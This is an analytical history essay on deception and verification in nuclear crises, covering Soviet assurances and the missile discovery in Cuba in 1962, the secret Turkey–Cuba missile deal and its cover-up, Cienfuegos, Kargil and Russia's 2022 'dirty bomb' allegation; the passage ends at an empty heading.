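People in Cuba saw the missiles and talked about them. The carriers knocked down telephone poles and mailboxes as they squeezed through small towns. According to Hansen, the Soviets and Cubans responded by feeding accurate reports of the deployment to Cuban exile groups and their newspapers, especially in Miami, because the CIA already considered these sources unreliable. Cuban intelligence had also intercepted some 17,000 letters that mentioned Soviet troops and missiles, and in late September it let them through to Miami.

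The deception depends on people judging a report partly by its source. Before 1962 the CIA had collected 211 reports of missile activity in Cuba, and Lehman says that every one was false or mistaken. An analyst with that experience expects to hear about missiles whether or not there are any, so another report tells him little, even if it is true. It can also make the next witness seem to be repeating a story the analyst has already dismissed. Meanwhile the Kennedys were hearing the false assurance from Dobrynin and Bolshakov, who had no such record of being wrong. CIA analysts read the refugee reports and the Kennedys heard the assurances, so it was seldom one person's job to weigh them against each other.

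The evidence that anyone planned the leaks is thin. Hansen relies on an article by one former Cuban intelligence officer, Domingo Amuchastegui, and cautions that no other such officer has published an account. Clark (2021), in *Soviet Deception and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, repeats the story, but takes it from Hansen. Absher denies that the CIA ignored the exiles, and says that some of its best reports came from them. Planned or not, bad reports were common. Clark cites McCone's later estimate that only six of about 3,500 reports of missiles from human sources were accurate, so the Soviets had little need to add false ones.

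A few of the true reports got through. One refugee reported seeing a convoy in Havana on 12 September carrying long objects under canvas, and identified them as SS-4s, missiles with a range of about 2,000 kilometres. Another reported a convoy heading towards San Cristóbal, in western Cuba, on 17 September. An agent inside Cuba reported secret work, apparently on missiles, in an area bounded by San Cristóbal and three other towns. By 3 October CIA analysts had asked for photographs of that area.

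They left their suspicions out of their regular reports because senior intelligence officials had banned any mention there of offensive weapons in Cuba. The subject had become politically explosive, and the officials feared leaks. Lehman thinks that without the ban, the president might have heard about San Cristóbal slightly more than a week earlier. But Lehman's account is not entirely candid. He told his superior in a covering note that he had attempted "to write around the President's role" in this part of the story. Absher reports that Kennedy wanted the tightest possible control over such information, and that on 11 October he asked McCone to hold back news of crated Soviet bombers until after the elections.

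### The flight of 14 October

McCone returned to Washington in late September, saw how little of Cuba the U-2s had covered, and pressed for flights over the whole island. On 9 October the Special Group, the committee that reviewed reconnaissance flights, gave San Cristóbal first priority, and the president approved. Bad weather caused another delay. On 14 October Air Force Major Richard Heyser flew over western Cuba and took 928 photographs in six minutes. He had strayed from his planned course, but his actual track happened to cross it over San Cristóbal.

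Analysts found a missile site in the pictures the next day, and the president learned of it on the morning of 16 October. Verification, which means checking a claim against evidence that the sender does not control, disproved six weeks of Soviet assurances in two days.

The sites were easy to recognise from above. The Soviets had brought camouflage nets made for conifer forests, which stood out among widely spaced palm trees, and they had to set out the launch equipment in a distinctive straight line. Yesin partly blames the secrecy of the planning, since none of the few officers who knew about the operation was a missile specialist. The CIA's *The Soviet Missile Base Venture in Cuba*, a later staff study, suggests another explanation: Khrushchev may have thought he could not hide the largest sites from aircraft, so he tried to deceive the Americans "without counting on it" and expected them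 to accept the missiles whenever they found them.

Oleg Penkovsky, a GRU colonel like Bolshakov, helped the analysts interpret the photographs. He had volunteered to spy for Britain and the United States in April 1961, and had photographed the secret manuals for the SS-4 and the longer-range SS-5. The manuals let analysts work out how far construction had got at each site and tell the president when it would be ready to fire. They mattered less for identifying the missiles, because the Americans also had earlier photographs of similar sites in the Soviet Union. Penkovsky gave no warning of the deployment. The KGB had been watching him since July, and by then he had lost his access to senior officers.

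### What the Americans still missed

The photographs revealed missiles much more reliably than troop numbers. By late October, about 41,900 Soviet personnel were in Cuba, roughly four times the American estimate, and they had tactical nuclear warheads that the Americans had not detected.

Yesin adds that by 27 October the Americans had found only five of the six launch positions. In their foreword to his paper, Graham Allison and Andrei Kokoshin point out that if Kennedy had bombed those five, the crews at the sixth could have fired on the United States. Yesin's figure is hard to reconcile with the CIA reports summarised by Absher, which list six medium-range sites on 27 October, five of them already operational, and 24 launchers the next day, as many as the Soviet plan had called for. Yesin may have confused the number found with the number ready to fire. The American count of missiles was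 certainly incomplete, since the Americans had seen 33 and the Soviets later said they had delivered 42.

### The Killian report and what it left out

The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, under James Killian, reported on 4 February 1963. It called the deployment a "near-total intelligence surprise" and largely blamed the way analysts had assessed and reported the signs, listing 35 examples of them. It also found that the CIA had too few agents in Cuba and that Washington had not made full use of reconnaissance aircraft. McCone replied that everybody had got the September estimate wrong, and that no agent's report with significant information on offensive missiles had arrived until after mid-September. Absher complains that the board made the intelligence agencies seem responsible for the shortage of flights, when Rusk and the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, had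 opposed the flights.

Hansen criticises the ten-page report for never mentioning deception. He believes that analysts trained to look for it would probably have uncovered the missiles long before 14 October. That overstates what was possible. Lehman calculates that no aircraft could have photographed missile equipment at San Cristóbal before 17 September, so even the most alert analysts could have gained only about four weeks. Training might not have been enough, either. In *The Perils of Analysis*, Smith (2007) reviews Kent's defence of the estimate and concludes that knowing about mental traps is not enough for analysts to escape them. But Hansen has a point about the exile reports. An analyst on guard against deception would have asked who might want the CIA to disbelieve a source, as well as how often the source had been wrong.

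### Would Washington have looked sooner without the assurances?

Bolshakov's message can have delayed very little. If he delivered it on 6 October, only three days passed before the Special Group ordered the flight over San Cristóbal. Any serious effect must have come from the assurances of early September, when Dobrynin spoke to Robert Kennedy and others and the Soviet government issued its public denial.

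Those assurances may have made the Kennedys less curious. The Wilson Quarterly's *Cuban Missile Crisis Legacies and Lessons* (1982) says that repeated Soviet pledges apparently deceived the president and his advisers. On 21 August McCone raised the possibility of medium-range missiles with Rusk, Bundy and Robert Kennedy. Dobrynin later promised Robert Kennedy that no such missiles would go to Cuba. All three men McCone had spoken to were at the White House meeting of 10 September, but Lehman found no record that anyone there discussed that possibility. If the president had thought Khrushchev was lying, he would probably have asked for another look at western Cuba and might have overruled Rusk.

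On the other hand, Robert Kennedy had heard Dobrynin's promise in person, and six days later he taunted Rusk for opposing the flights. Rusk opposed them because he was afraid of losing an aircraft, and he would have been just as afraid if Dobrynin had said nothing. Kent's analysts would have written much the same estimate without the promise, because they reasoned from Soviet habits and interests.

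Bad weather also limited what a more suspicious president could have gained. No U-2 got usable pictures anywhere over Cuba between 5 and 26 September. Lehman's weather figures cover only the areas still on the flight programme, so western Cuba may have had some clear days, but late September is a reasonable guess for the earliest likely discovery of the missiles. On that guess, the assurances delayed discovery by two or three weeks at most, and quite possibly not at all. The Kennedys believed them partly because they matched what most of their own experts already thought.

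Robert Kennedy wrote in his memoir that Khrushchev had deceived the administration but that its members had also fooled themselves. He also claimed that no official had ever suggested to the president that the build-up would include missiles. But McCone had done so repeatedly in August, and Robert Kennedy had attended the meeting on August 21 at which officials discussed what to do if the Soviets sent missiles.

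## What did the private channels do after the missiles were found?

By 23 October 1962, the day after President Kennedy's television address, his brother Robert was in private contact with the Soviet side again. The crisis ended five days later, and part of the settlement came from a private talk between Robert Kennedy and Dobrynin, who had delivered several of the false assurances. The two governments trusted each other no more than before, but this time the Americans were asking for something their own aircraft could check, while their forces openly prepared to attack. Two other private exchanges that week were backed by neither a way to check nor a military threat, and they mostly caused confusion.

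### Two journalists and an unauthorised trade

The United States had nuclear-armed Jupiter missiles in Turkey, and the president's advisers had repeatedly discussed trading them for the missiles in Cuba. On 23 October two journalists separately suggested this trade to Bolshakov: Frank Holeman, who had introduced him to Robert Kennedy the year before, and Charles Bartlett, a syndicated columnist and close friend of the president. The Kennedys no longer believed the messages Bolshakov brought from Moscow, but he could still deliver messages to the Soviet leadership.

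Philip Zelikow, who co-edited the transcripts of the president's secret recordings, writes in The American Interest that Bolshakov told Moscow both journalists had raised the trade. Zelikow thinks it reasonable to assume that Robert Kennedy had suggested it to them. The president apparently had not approved it. The day before, he had told Secretary of State Dean Rusk that he would negotiate over the Jupiters only after the Soviets agreed to remove their missiles from Cuba. On the evening of the meetings, Robert Kennedy described them to the president in a taped conversation and did not mention a trade. He may have given the journalists his brother's two-stage version, which they or Bolshakov then garbled. Bolshakov did report a remark by Holeman that may have referred to two stages.

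Zelikow argues that the idea of a missile trade helped to make 27 October one of the most dangerous days in history. On the 26th Khrushchev had written privately to Kennedy, implying that an American promise not to invade Cuba would be enough. The next morning he publicly demanded that the United States also remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey. The Turkish government was bound to denounce a public demand, and Khrushchev seemed to be preparing for a long argument while his crews finished the missile sites. Zelikow thinks Bolshakov's report probably did much to prompt the demand, along with a newspaper column by Walter Lippmann that suggested the same trade.

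Khrushchev might have made the demand anyway. His deputy, Anastas Mikoyan, told Castro that Soviet leaders had not thought about the bases in Turkey until Lippmann raised them. Raymond Garthoff notes this in his introduction to Soviet documents in the same journal issue as Fursenko and Naftali's *Using KGB Documents*. Mikoyan's silence about Bolshakov proves little, because he would hardly have told Castro about a secret message. But the worst event of the day, when a U-2 was shot down over Cuba and its pilot killed, had nothing to do with the Jupiters. The journalists had also given Khrushchev a fair idea of what the president would eventually accept, though they had no authority to offer it.

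### What the KGB's files show about Scali and Feklisov

The reporter John Scali and the KGB officer Aleksandr Feklisov each said the other had proposed a deal over lunch on 26 October. Fursenko and Naftali read Feklisov's cables in the Russian intelligence archives and concluded that the Soviet government had not started the exchange. Feklisov had to explain to his own headquarters who Scali was, which he would not have needed to do if Moscow had chosen Scali as a channel to the White House.

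Scali recalled that Feklisov was haggard and afraid of war, but Feklisov reported in his cable that Scali was the frightened one. According to the cable, Scali asked whether the Soviets would occupy West Berlin if the United States attacked Cuba, and Feklisov said they would do at least that. Scali then wondered aloud why Castro couldn't offer to remove the missiles in return for a guarantee against attack. Feklisov did not take this as an American offer. In his memoirs he denies that the two men discussed any settlement at that lunch, which contradicts his cable. Fursenko and Naftali suggest that the two men, both frightened, had seized on a formula that U Thant, the acting head of the United Nations, and others had been promoting since 24 October.

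Feklisov waited until about midnight to send his report. It reached Moscow at 2:20 p.m. on 27 October, nearly a day after Khrushchev had sent his first letter. The KGB chairman's office held it for four hours, and by the time the Foreign Ministry received a copy, Khrushchev had sent his second letter. Scali scolded Feklisov on the 27th for the new demand about Turkey, but Feklisov's report of that conversation reached the ministry an hour after Khrushchev had publicly given in.

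The talks had much more effect in Washington. In his letter of the 26th, Khrushchev promised only that Soviet ships would carry no arms to Cuba, and hinted that his military specialists might then become unnecessary. The White House read the letter alongside Scali's report and took the two together as an offer to dismantle the missile bases. Khrushchev had not quite made that offer, but Kennedy accepted it, and Khrushchev then agreed to it. However, the same misreading made Khrushchev seem to be going back on his word when he made his demand about Turkey.

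### Robert Kennedy and Dobrynin on 27 October

Robert Kennedy began his own talks with Dobrynin on 23 October by saying that he had come on his own and not on the president's instructions. This was a small untruth, since Kennedy told the president that he had made his points "as you suggested". Four days later he called Dobrynin to the Justice Department at 7:45 in the evening and said that he was speaking for his brother.

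The two men's accounts agree on most of what followed. Kennedy said that an American plane had been shot down, that American aircraft would soon fire back, and that the missile bases had to go. He wanted an answer the next day. In return, the United States would promise that nobody would invade Cuba.

Accounts of the meeting between Robert Kennedy and Dobrynin disagree about the Jupiter missiles in Turkey. In *Cable, Ambassador Dobrynin to the Soviet Foreign Ministry, Meeting with Robert Kennedy* (1962), Dobrynin reports asking, "And what about Turkey?" According to the cable, Kennedy replied that if this was the only obstacle, the president saw no insurmountable difficulty. The United States would need four or five months to remove the missiles, but it could say nothing in public, because NATO had formally decided to put them there and a unilateral announcement would split the alliance.

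In his *Memorandum for Dean Rusk on Meeting with Anatoly F. Dobrynin* (1962), Kennedy wrote that he told Dobrynin there could be "no quid pro quo" and that the decision belonged to NATO. In the typed text he added that he had mentioned four or five months, on Rusk's instructions, and was sure these matters could be resolved satisfactorily, but someone crossed that sentence out by hand. Hershberg, in *New Evidence on the Cuban Missile Crisis*, thinks it was Kennedy and calls the result a "blatant falsification". If Kennedy was trying to hide the timetable, he was careless, because he left it in another memorandum to Rusk with the same date.

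Dobrynin's version is more believable. Theodore Sorensen, who edited Robert Kennedy's memoir of the crisis after Kennedy's death, admitted at a 1989 conference in Moscow that Kennedy's diary had been "very explicit that this was part of the deal" and that he had cut the passage. The National Security Archive documents this admission in its collection of accounts of Kennedy's meeting with Dobrynin.

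Rusk and McGeorge Bundy maintained that Robert Kennedy had only passed on information about missiles that were leaving Turkey anyway. Rusk telephoned during the meeting to stress the point. But Bundy also recalled that Kennedy was to warn Dobrynin that any Soviet mention of the assurance would make it void. The assurance was in effect a deal, because it depended on Soviet silence and on the removal of the missiles from Cuba.

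Robert Kennedy was not strictly accurate even with Dobrynin. He said that only two or three people in Washington besides himself and his brother knew about the offer, but Bundy counted nine at the meeting that approved it. Kennedy was probably trying to stress how secret the offer was, and the exaggeration did not harm the Soviets.

### Why Khrushchev could act on the message

Khrushchev had no particular reason to trust Robert Kennedy, but he did not need to trust him much, because each side could check most of what the other promised. If the Soviets agreed to stop work on the bases but kept building, American aircraft would photograph the work. Kennedy told Dobrynin that the flights would continue because the United States had no other quick way to follow the construction. If the Americans did not remove the Jupiter missiles from Turkey as promised, Moscow would know by spring. Nobody could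 verify that the United States did not intend to invade Cuba, but the president promised publicly not to, and an invasion would have been obvious. The September assurances, by contrast, had been useful to Moscow only as long as nobody checked them.

The Soviets took the greater risk, because they had to remove their missiles months before the Americans removed theirs. But Khrushchev could embarrass Kennedy in front of his allies by revealing the secret deal. If he had revealed it early, the Americans would not have removed their Jupiter missiles from Turkey. But he would have had little reason to stay quiet if Kennedy had broken the promise to remove them.

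The deadline made stalling less useful, because a government that only wanted time to finish its missiles could not have gained much by talking. Kennedy and Dobrynin both recorded that Kennedy denied giving an ultimatum, though by his own account he also said that if the Soviets did not remove the bases, "we would remove them". He asked for a clear answer without a long discussion, and gave Dobrynin the number of a direct telephone line to the White House.

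Khrushchev also had evidence of American intentions that did not come from Robert Kennedy. According to Zelikow, he feared further escalation, partly because he could see the United States preparing for war, and before Dobrynin's cable arrived he had already told the ruling Presidium that he would give in. On 30 October he told the Czechoslovak leader, Antonín Novotný, that Moscow "had to act very quickly" as the United States threatened to invade, according to the minutes in the National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60* (2022). The cable made the decision to give in more urgent, but the offer about the Jupiters cannot have caused that decision.

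Historians have asked whether the threat was a bluff. Zelikow points out that on 29 October Kennedy told the heads of the Navy and the Marine Corps that he had decided on Saturday night to begin air strikes on Tuesday. That is good evidence that it was not, although Kennedy may have wanted to sound resolute to two commanders who were planning an invasion.

Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein, in a commentary that the National Security Archive reprints, point out how much Robert Kennedy conceded. Dobrynin quotes him as saying that if the Americans bombed the bases, the Soviet Union would "undoubtedly" strike back somewhere in Europe, and millions would die. This weakened his threat by giving the Americans an obvious reason not to carry it out. Lebow and Stein think Kennedy was asking for help avoiding a war neither side wanted. In his own memorandum, he sounds tougher and stresses that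 Russians would die as well as Americans. If Dobrynin quoted him correctly, the admission may have made the rest of his message easier to believe, because someone bluffing would have played down the danger to his own side.

### The letter that Robert Kennedy handed back

On 28 October, Radio Moscow broadcast Khrushchev's acceptance an hour and a half before Dobrynin received instructions to deliver it. Robert Kennedy told Dobrynin that it was "a great relief" and that he would finally be able to see his children. *Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the USA Dobrynin to USSR MFA* (1962) also reports that Kennedy again asked for strict secrecy about Turkey and said that even the president's press secretary did not know.

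Khrushchev wanted the understanding in writing, so he set it out in a private letter to the president. Dobrynin brought the letter to Robert Kennedy on 29 October, and Kennedy returned it the next day.

By Dobrynin's account, Kennedy confirmed the understanding twice but refused to exchange letters about it. He said such a letter might come to light years later and do "irreparable harm" to his political career. He guessed that Moscow wanted a document because it did not believe him, and he blamed the missiles for the suspicion between them. He could offer only his word, and he invited Dobrynin to check it with Rusk or Llewellyn Thompson. Dobrynin took the letter back without waiting for instructions because he thought refusing to take it would only weaken the promise Kennedy had just repeated.

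Kennedy's own account, in the National Security Archive's *Memorandum for the Secretary of State from the Attorney General* (1962), is almost the reverse. He calls the letter misleading and repeats that there could never be a deal over the Turkish bases, and Dobrynin says he understands. When Dobrynin promises that his government will never publish the correspondence, Kennedy replies that the Soviets had also told him they never intended to put missiles in Cuba.

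The September deception had therefore made him less willing to leave a document in Soviet hands, or at least had given him a good excuse not to. The excuse may have mattered more, since a politician with his ambitions would have wanted that letter back even if the Soviets had never lied to him.

### What Washington told everybody else

President Kennedy began concealing the deal on the day Khrushchev gave in. He telephoned the three living former presidents and misled them all. He told Dwight Eisenhower that "we couldn't get into that deal" over Turkey, and told Harry Truman that he had rejected it.

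The National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis Cover-Up* (2022) also describes how Kennedy used the press. In December the *Saturday Evening Post* published an inside account of the crisis by Charles Bartlett and Stewart Alsop, the brother of the columnist who had exposed Bolshakov. It quoted an unnamed official as saying that Adlai Stevenson, the ambassador to the United Nations, had "wanted a Munich" because he favoured trading bases. The historian Gregg Herken found that the official was Kennedy, who had pencilled the line into a draft. Kennedy was attacking Stevenson for proposing much the same bargain that Kennedy had secretly made, and he then asked an aide to assure Stevenson that the president had never discussed the crisis with Bartlett.

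The allies were not told the truth either. Bundy wrote that the nine men who knew about the assurance agreed to tell nobody else, partly because even a private promise might look like the betrayal of an ally. Officials explained the order to remove the Jupiters by saying that the crisis had convinced the president he did not want them in Turkey. Bundy called this explanation accurate but incomplete. Holland (2005), in *The "Photo Gap" that Delayed Discovery of Missiles*, is less charitable and attributes the survival of the secret, which lasted more than 25 years, partly to "public dissembling" and "private disinformation".

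Moscow kept the secret as well. Mikoyan did not tell Castro, who found the idea of trading away the missiles in Cuba repugnant. Hershberg notes that on 1 November Gromyko ordered the Soviet negotiators in New York not to mention Turkey "in any circumstances". Khrushchev knew more about the deal than the Turkish government or the American public did.

### Counting missiles on ships' decks

Khrushchev had agreed, without asking Castro, that the United Nations could verify the dismantling of the bases. On 30 October President Kennedy suspended reconnaissance flights and active blockade operations while U Thant tried to arrange inspections, according to the Navy Department Library's *The Naval Quarantine of Cuba, 1962*. Castro refused to allow inspections. He was furious that the two governments had settled the matter without him. When Mikoyan suggested inspecting Soviet ships in a Cuban port,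 Castro asked why the Americans could not inspect them on the high seas, which he said would have the same effect without humiliating Cuba.

The two governments did turn to checking the missiles on the ships. In the State Department's *Telegram 1200 to USUN, November 5*, American officials said they would much prefer to put inspectors on board but would accept a check from alongside if the Soviets carried the equipment in view on deck. The Naval History and Heritage Command holds a Navy photograph of the freighter *Fizik Kurchatov* leaving with six missiles on 7 November. By 19 November the CIA was tracking five ships carrying a total of 28 missiles home.

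Counting the departing missiles at sea could not show that none remained in Cuba. The Soviets might have hidden some or might bring others back, so the State Department kept asking for inspections in Cuba, but it never got them. The president lifted the blockade on 20 November, after Khrushchev also agreed to withdraw his Il-28 bombers.

### The warheads that Washington did not know about

Nuclear warheads are much smaller than the missiles that carry them, and the Americans had more trouble verifying that they were gone. During the talks in New York, Stevenson pressed the Soviet deputy foreign minister, Vasily Kuznetsov, on how anyone could check. The State Department's *Telegram From the Mission to the United Nations* records his answer that it was absurd to suspect the Soviets of leaving warheads behind, since a warhead without a missile was not a weapon.

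He was probably right about the medium-range missiles. The National Security Archive (2013) concludes from Soviet records that their 36 warheads left on the freighter *Aleksandrovsk* in early November. But the Soviets also had 98 tactical nuclear warheads in Cuba, for use on or near a battlefield. Eighty were for cruise missiles with a range of about 180 kilometres, twelve were for short-range Luna rockets, and six were bombs for the Il-28s. Kuznetsov's argument did not cover these, because the Soviets had not been planning to remove the launchers. It is unclear whether he knew about the warheads.

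The Americans had photographed Luna launchers on 25 October but discounted the possibility that they had nuclear warheads, and they mistook the cruise missiles for conventional coastal defences. Moscow at first intended to leave the tactical weapons behind. Soviet troops were unloading warheads from the *Aleksandrovsk* on the night that Robert Kennedy and Dobrynin met. Khrushchev had promised to remove "the weapons you call offensive", and the Americans had not called these weapons offensive because they did not know about them. He could therefore have kept them without breaking the literal terms of his promise, though Kennedy had asked for the removal of all weapons systems capable of offensive use.

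Mikoyan told the Cubans on 13 November that even inspectors on the ground would find it practically impossible to locate the warheads. He changed his mind about leaving them in Cuba because Castro had ordered his gunners to fire on low-flying American aircraft and had told Cuba's representative at the United Nations that the country possessed tactical nuclear weapons and should keep them. Mikoyan decided Moscow could not control such an ally. On 22 November he recommended taking the warheads home, and the Presidium agreed. Castro pleaded with him that night to leave them, pointing out that the Americans did not know they were there and that the Cubans could hide them in caves.

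The warheads left the port of Mariel on 1 December on the freighter *Arkhangelsk*. American intelligence did not know what the ship was carrying. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, learned from Soviet veterans at a conference in Havana in 1992 that tactical nuclear weapons had been part of the operation.

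## Has the same thing happened in other nuclear crises?

No later crisis on record exactly repeats 1962, when Khrushchev knowingly sent a specific false denial through people the Kennedys trusted. The nearest later case is Cienfuegos in 1970, where the Soviet message was vague enough to defend afterwards. It is unclear how much Pakistan's prime minister knew during the Kargil crisis in 1999. In 1979 and 2022, the recipients disbelieved the messages from the start. In 1969, China's leaders mistakenly expected a Soviet deception and prepared for it.

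### A submarine tender at Cienfuegos, 1970

On 4 August 1970 Yuli Vorontsov, who was running the Soviet embassy in Washington while Dobrynin was away, called on Henry Kissinger at the White House. Kissinger's (1970) *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs* describes him as extremely cordial. Vorontsov read out a note complaining that Cuban exiles in the United States were resuming sabotage. It added that Moscow still kept to "the understanding on this question reached in the past" and expected Washington to do the same. When Kissinger asked what he thought the understanding was, Vorontsov said that the United States would not invade Cuba. Kissinger does not record him mentioning what the Soviet Union was supposed to do in return.

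The understanding was the bargain that had ended the missile crisis. When Nixon asked for its precise wording, his staff could only collect extracts from the letters of 1962. In a memorandum the State Department has published, they called the understanding implicit and "never formally buttoned down". Castro had blocked the inspections, so Washington had never formalized its promise not to invade.

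Kissinger replied on 7 August. He took the Soviet assurance to mean that Moscow would put no offensive or nuclear weapons "on Cuban soil", a phrase that did not cover submarines in a harbour. He promised that the United States would not use military force to change Cuba's government, and said that the president was showing restraint by not increasing reconnaissance. According to his memoirs, quoted in the State Department's *Editorial Note*, he and Nixon wondered whether the Soviet note was "a token of Soviet goodwill" before a summit. When the FBI reported that exiles planned to sink a Soviet tanker, the Coast Guard sent a cutter to escort it.

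Kissinger was more careful that month with a much less important message. A New York film distributor, whom the KGB had spent years cultivating as a way into the White House, reported that Moscow wanted Nixon to visit by the end of October. Kissinger asked Vorontsov whether this was serious, and Vorontsov said the man had exaggerated. Kissinger could not check the note about Cuba as easily, because only the people who had sent it could confirm it.

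On 18 September Kissinger told Nixon that reconnaissance photographs showed a probable submarine base in Cienfuegos Bay. A submarine tender, a ship that supplies and repairs submarines, lay beside four new buoys. There were submarine nets, two barges and new barracks on an island in the bay. Richard Helms, the director of the CIA, said analysts had noticed football pitches but no baseball fields, which suggested that the residents were Soviet.

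It is uncertain when the work began, and the date affects how deceptive the August note appears. Admiral Thomas Moorer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought the Soviets had done all the work between 15 August and 15 September, starting about a week after Kissinger's reply. Helms said the first evidence dated from the spring. If Helms was right, work had begun before Vorontsov read out his note. Even on Moorer's dates, Moscow had probably planned the installation by the time Vorontsov read the note, because sending a tender and barges across an ocean takes preparation.

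### Was the August note a lie?

At a meeting on 19 September, Kissinger asked whether the Soviet activity violated an international understanding and answered, "Probably not." U. Alexis Johnson, a senior State Department official, pointed out that the letters of 1962 covered only land-based missiles and Il-28 bombers. Three days later, a memorandum prepared in Kissinger's name for Nixon considered several explanations, including that the Soviets "lied to us as in 1962" to create a record they could use later. Its preferred explanation was that Moscow was expanding its naval presence step by step and had reaffirmed the understanding to find out how much Washington would tolerate.

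William Hyland, the member of Kissinger's staff who drafted much of this analysis, also predicted that Moscow would defend itself by saying that Soviet warships had already visited Cuba without an American protest, so Washington knew about the visits when it reaffirmed the understanding. This defence makes it hard to call the note a lie, because nothing in it was plainly untrue. But if Moscow had already planned the installation, the note was still misleading, because it encouraged the Americans to relax about Cuba just before the tender arrived. Hyland also thought a more innocent explanation was possible, that the Soviets wanted a new American promise to show Castro. American documents cannot show which explanation is correct.

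They also do not show what Vorontsov knew. Kissinger noted that Vorontsov had no authority to negotiate and kept strictly to his instructions. On 1 October Vorontsov told an American official that there were no grounds for concern but refused to say whether the Soviet Union would establish a base.

Hyland worried about Washington "making a crisis over three barges and one submarine tender". Kissinger avoided this by giving Moscow a way out. On 25 September the Pentagon released details of the installation by mistake, and that afternoon Kissinger met Dobrynin, whose face was "ashen". Kissinger told him that Nixon regarded the August message, followed by the construction, as "an act of bad faith", but that Washington would treat the matter as a training exercise if the ships left, especially the tender. Dobrynin asked whether the installation violated the understanding. Kissinger said he believed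 it did, but called this "a legalistic question".

Moscow replied on 6 October that it had done nothing in Cuba to contradict the understanding. Kissinger reported to Nixon that Dobrynin would not rule out visits by Soviet submarines but had said they would not come in an operational capacity. Three days later Kissinger gave Dobrynin a note setting out how Washington would judge Soviet installations in Cuba, something the two governments had failed to set out in August. The tender left Cienfuegos on 10 October, according to a footnote in the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, and the Pentagon then said the Soviet Union was probably not building a base. Moscow did not give up altogether, and another memorandum published by the State Department records Kissinger protesting to Dobrynin after a news report that the tender and some submarines were going back.

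The August note neither helped nor hurt Moscow much. Aircraft found the installation within about six weeks, and U-2s then flew over it at least every three days. Kissinger refused to discuss the Middle East with Dobrynin until they had dealt with Cuba, but at the meeting where he complained of bad faith, he also told Dobrynin that Nixon was willing to hold a summit in Moscow. American good faith also had limits. Less than seven weeks after Kissinger's promise about Cuba, Nixon asked whether the CIA could restart its exile operations there. Helms told him that the agency had dismantled them.

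### What did Nawaz Sharif know about Kargil?

In February 1999, nine months after India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons, the Indian prime minister, Atal Bihari Vajpayee, rode a bus to Lahore for a summit with his Pakistani counterpart, Nawaz Sharif. Pakistan's army chief, General Pervez Musharraf, had by then approved an operation to occupy heights near Kargil, on the Indian side of the line dividing Kashmir, the Hindustan Times (2024) reports. Indian troops had left their posts there for the winter. Pakistan at first passed its soldiers off as local militants, according to EBSCO's *Kargil War*. The Indian army noticed the intruders in early May and took about two more weeks to realise they were Pakistani soldiers, ThePrint reports.

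When Vajpayee telephoned Sharif, he complained that he had been treated shabbily after his welcome at Lahore, according to a memoir by the former Pakistani foreign minister Khurshid Mahmood Kasuri, quoted by Radhakrishna. Sharif answered that he did not know what Vajpayee was talking about and would ask Musharraf. Dawn's *Nawaz, Vajpayee spoke over phone in midst of Kargil war, says book*, which draws on a book by Vajpayee's private secretary, reports that the two prime ministers spoke at least five times during the war. Vajpayee came to believe that Musharraf had tricked Sharif into the conflict.

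If Vajpayee was right, Sharif was an unwitting messenger for his own army. Musharraf insisted he had briefed Sharif before the Lahore summit, which would make Sharif's welcome there a deception. Rediff sets out the conflicting accounts. Sharif said one army briefing had been about tourism, and another meeting was in the open air with tourists wandering about. Sartaj Aziz, his foreign minister, was at the briefing on 5 February and contradicted Musharraf.

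All three had reasons to distort the truth. Musharraf overthrew Sharif that October and needed him to share the blame, Sharif needed people to believe he hadn't known, and Aziz had served in Sharif's cabinet. General Shahid Aziz, who criticized the operation, had less reason to protect Sharif. The Foreign Policy Association reports his view that Sharif knew something was going on but "was not fully in the picture". This is the most plausible version, because a general could easily have described the plan to Sharif as help for militants without mentioning how many soldiers were involved. It excuses Sharif less later in the war, because Musharraf's account includes a detailed briefing on 17 May, after which Sharif could hardly have claimed to know nothing.

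The private envoys had the same difficulty. R.K. Mishra, an Indian journalist and think-tank head, and Niaz Naik, a former Pakistani foreign secretary, were secretly discussing a settlement in Kashmir. According to Outlook India's *LoC As Border*, Naik later said that Sharif had not known the scale of the Kargil operation and that the army had not known about the talks. He also said that without Kargil the two countries would have reached an agreement by September or October. Another former foreign secretary, Shamshad Ahmad Khan, recalls a wartime draft deal for a phased withdrawal, which he says a leak destroyed (Kashmir Times' *Trump’s Boast Rekindles Kargil’s Buried Secret*). Negotiators often remember being close to success, so both claims need caution. But if Naik described the secrecy correctly, he could have given India a sincere but unreliable assurance about the Pakistani army.

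Fighting on the heights and an intercepted conversation exposed the cover story. According to Dawn, Indian intelligence bugged a conversation between Musharraf, who was visiting China, and his chief of general staff, and then published it. The war killed 527 Indian soldiers and wounded 1,363, according to the Hindustan Times, and Pakistan also lost many soldiers. It also wrecked the peace process begun at Lahore. In July President Bill Clinton told Sharif to withdraw without compensation. Bruce Riedel, a former CIA officer who worked at the White House at the time, recalls in *Kargil war* that officials feared a nuclear exchange. Sharif agreed to pull back and later lost his job because of it.

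### The "dirty bomb" calls of October 2022

On 23 October 2022, eight months into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russian defence minister Sergei Shoigu telephoned several Western counterparts. According to DW's *Ukraine updates* (2022), he told them that Moscow suspected Ukraine of planning to use a "dirty bomb", a conventional explosive laced with radioactive material. In a statement published by the UK government (2022), the British, French and American foreign ministers called the allegation "transparently false" and warned Russia against using it as a pretext for escalation.

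Shoigu made an accusation over official telephone lines, whereas Bolshakov and Dobrynin had offered assurances through back channels. But a false accusation can also shift blame in advance for something the sender plans to do. If Western governments had believed Shoigu and a radioactive device had then gone off in Ukraine, they might have blamed Kyiv, at least for the first few days. The three governments made it much harder to shift blame this way by publishing their answer at once.

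Ukraine invited inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, to the sites Russia had named. In early November they reported no sign of undeclared nuclear activity. It is unclear whether Shoigu knew the allegation was false. He might have been repeating a bad intelligence report, but Western governments had little reason to assume so, because Russian officials had repeatedly denied planning an invasion before it began. Moscow risked very little by making the calls, since it already had almost no credibility with the people Shoigu called.

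### Brezhnev's reply on the hotline

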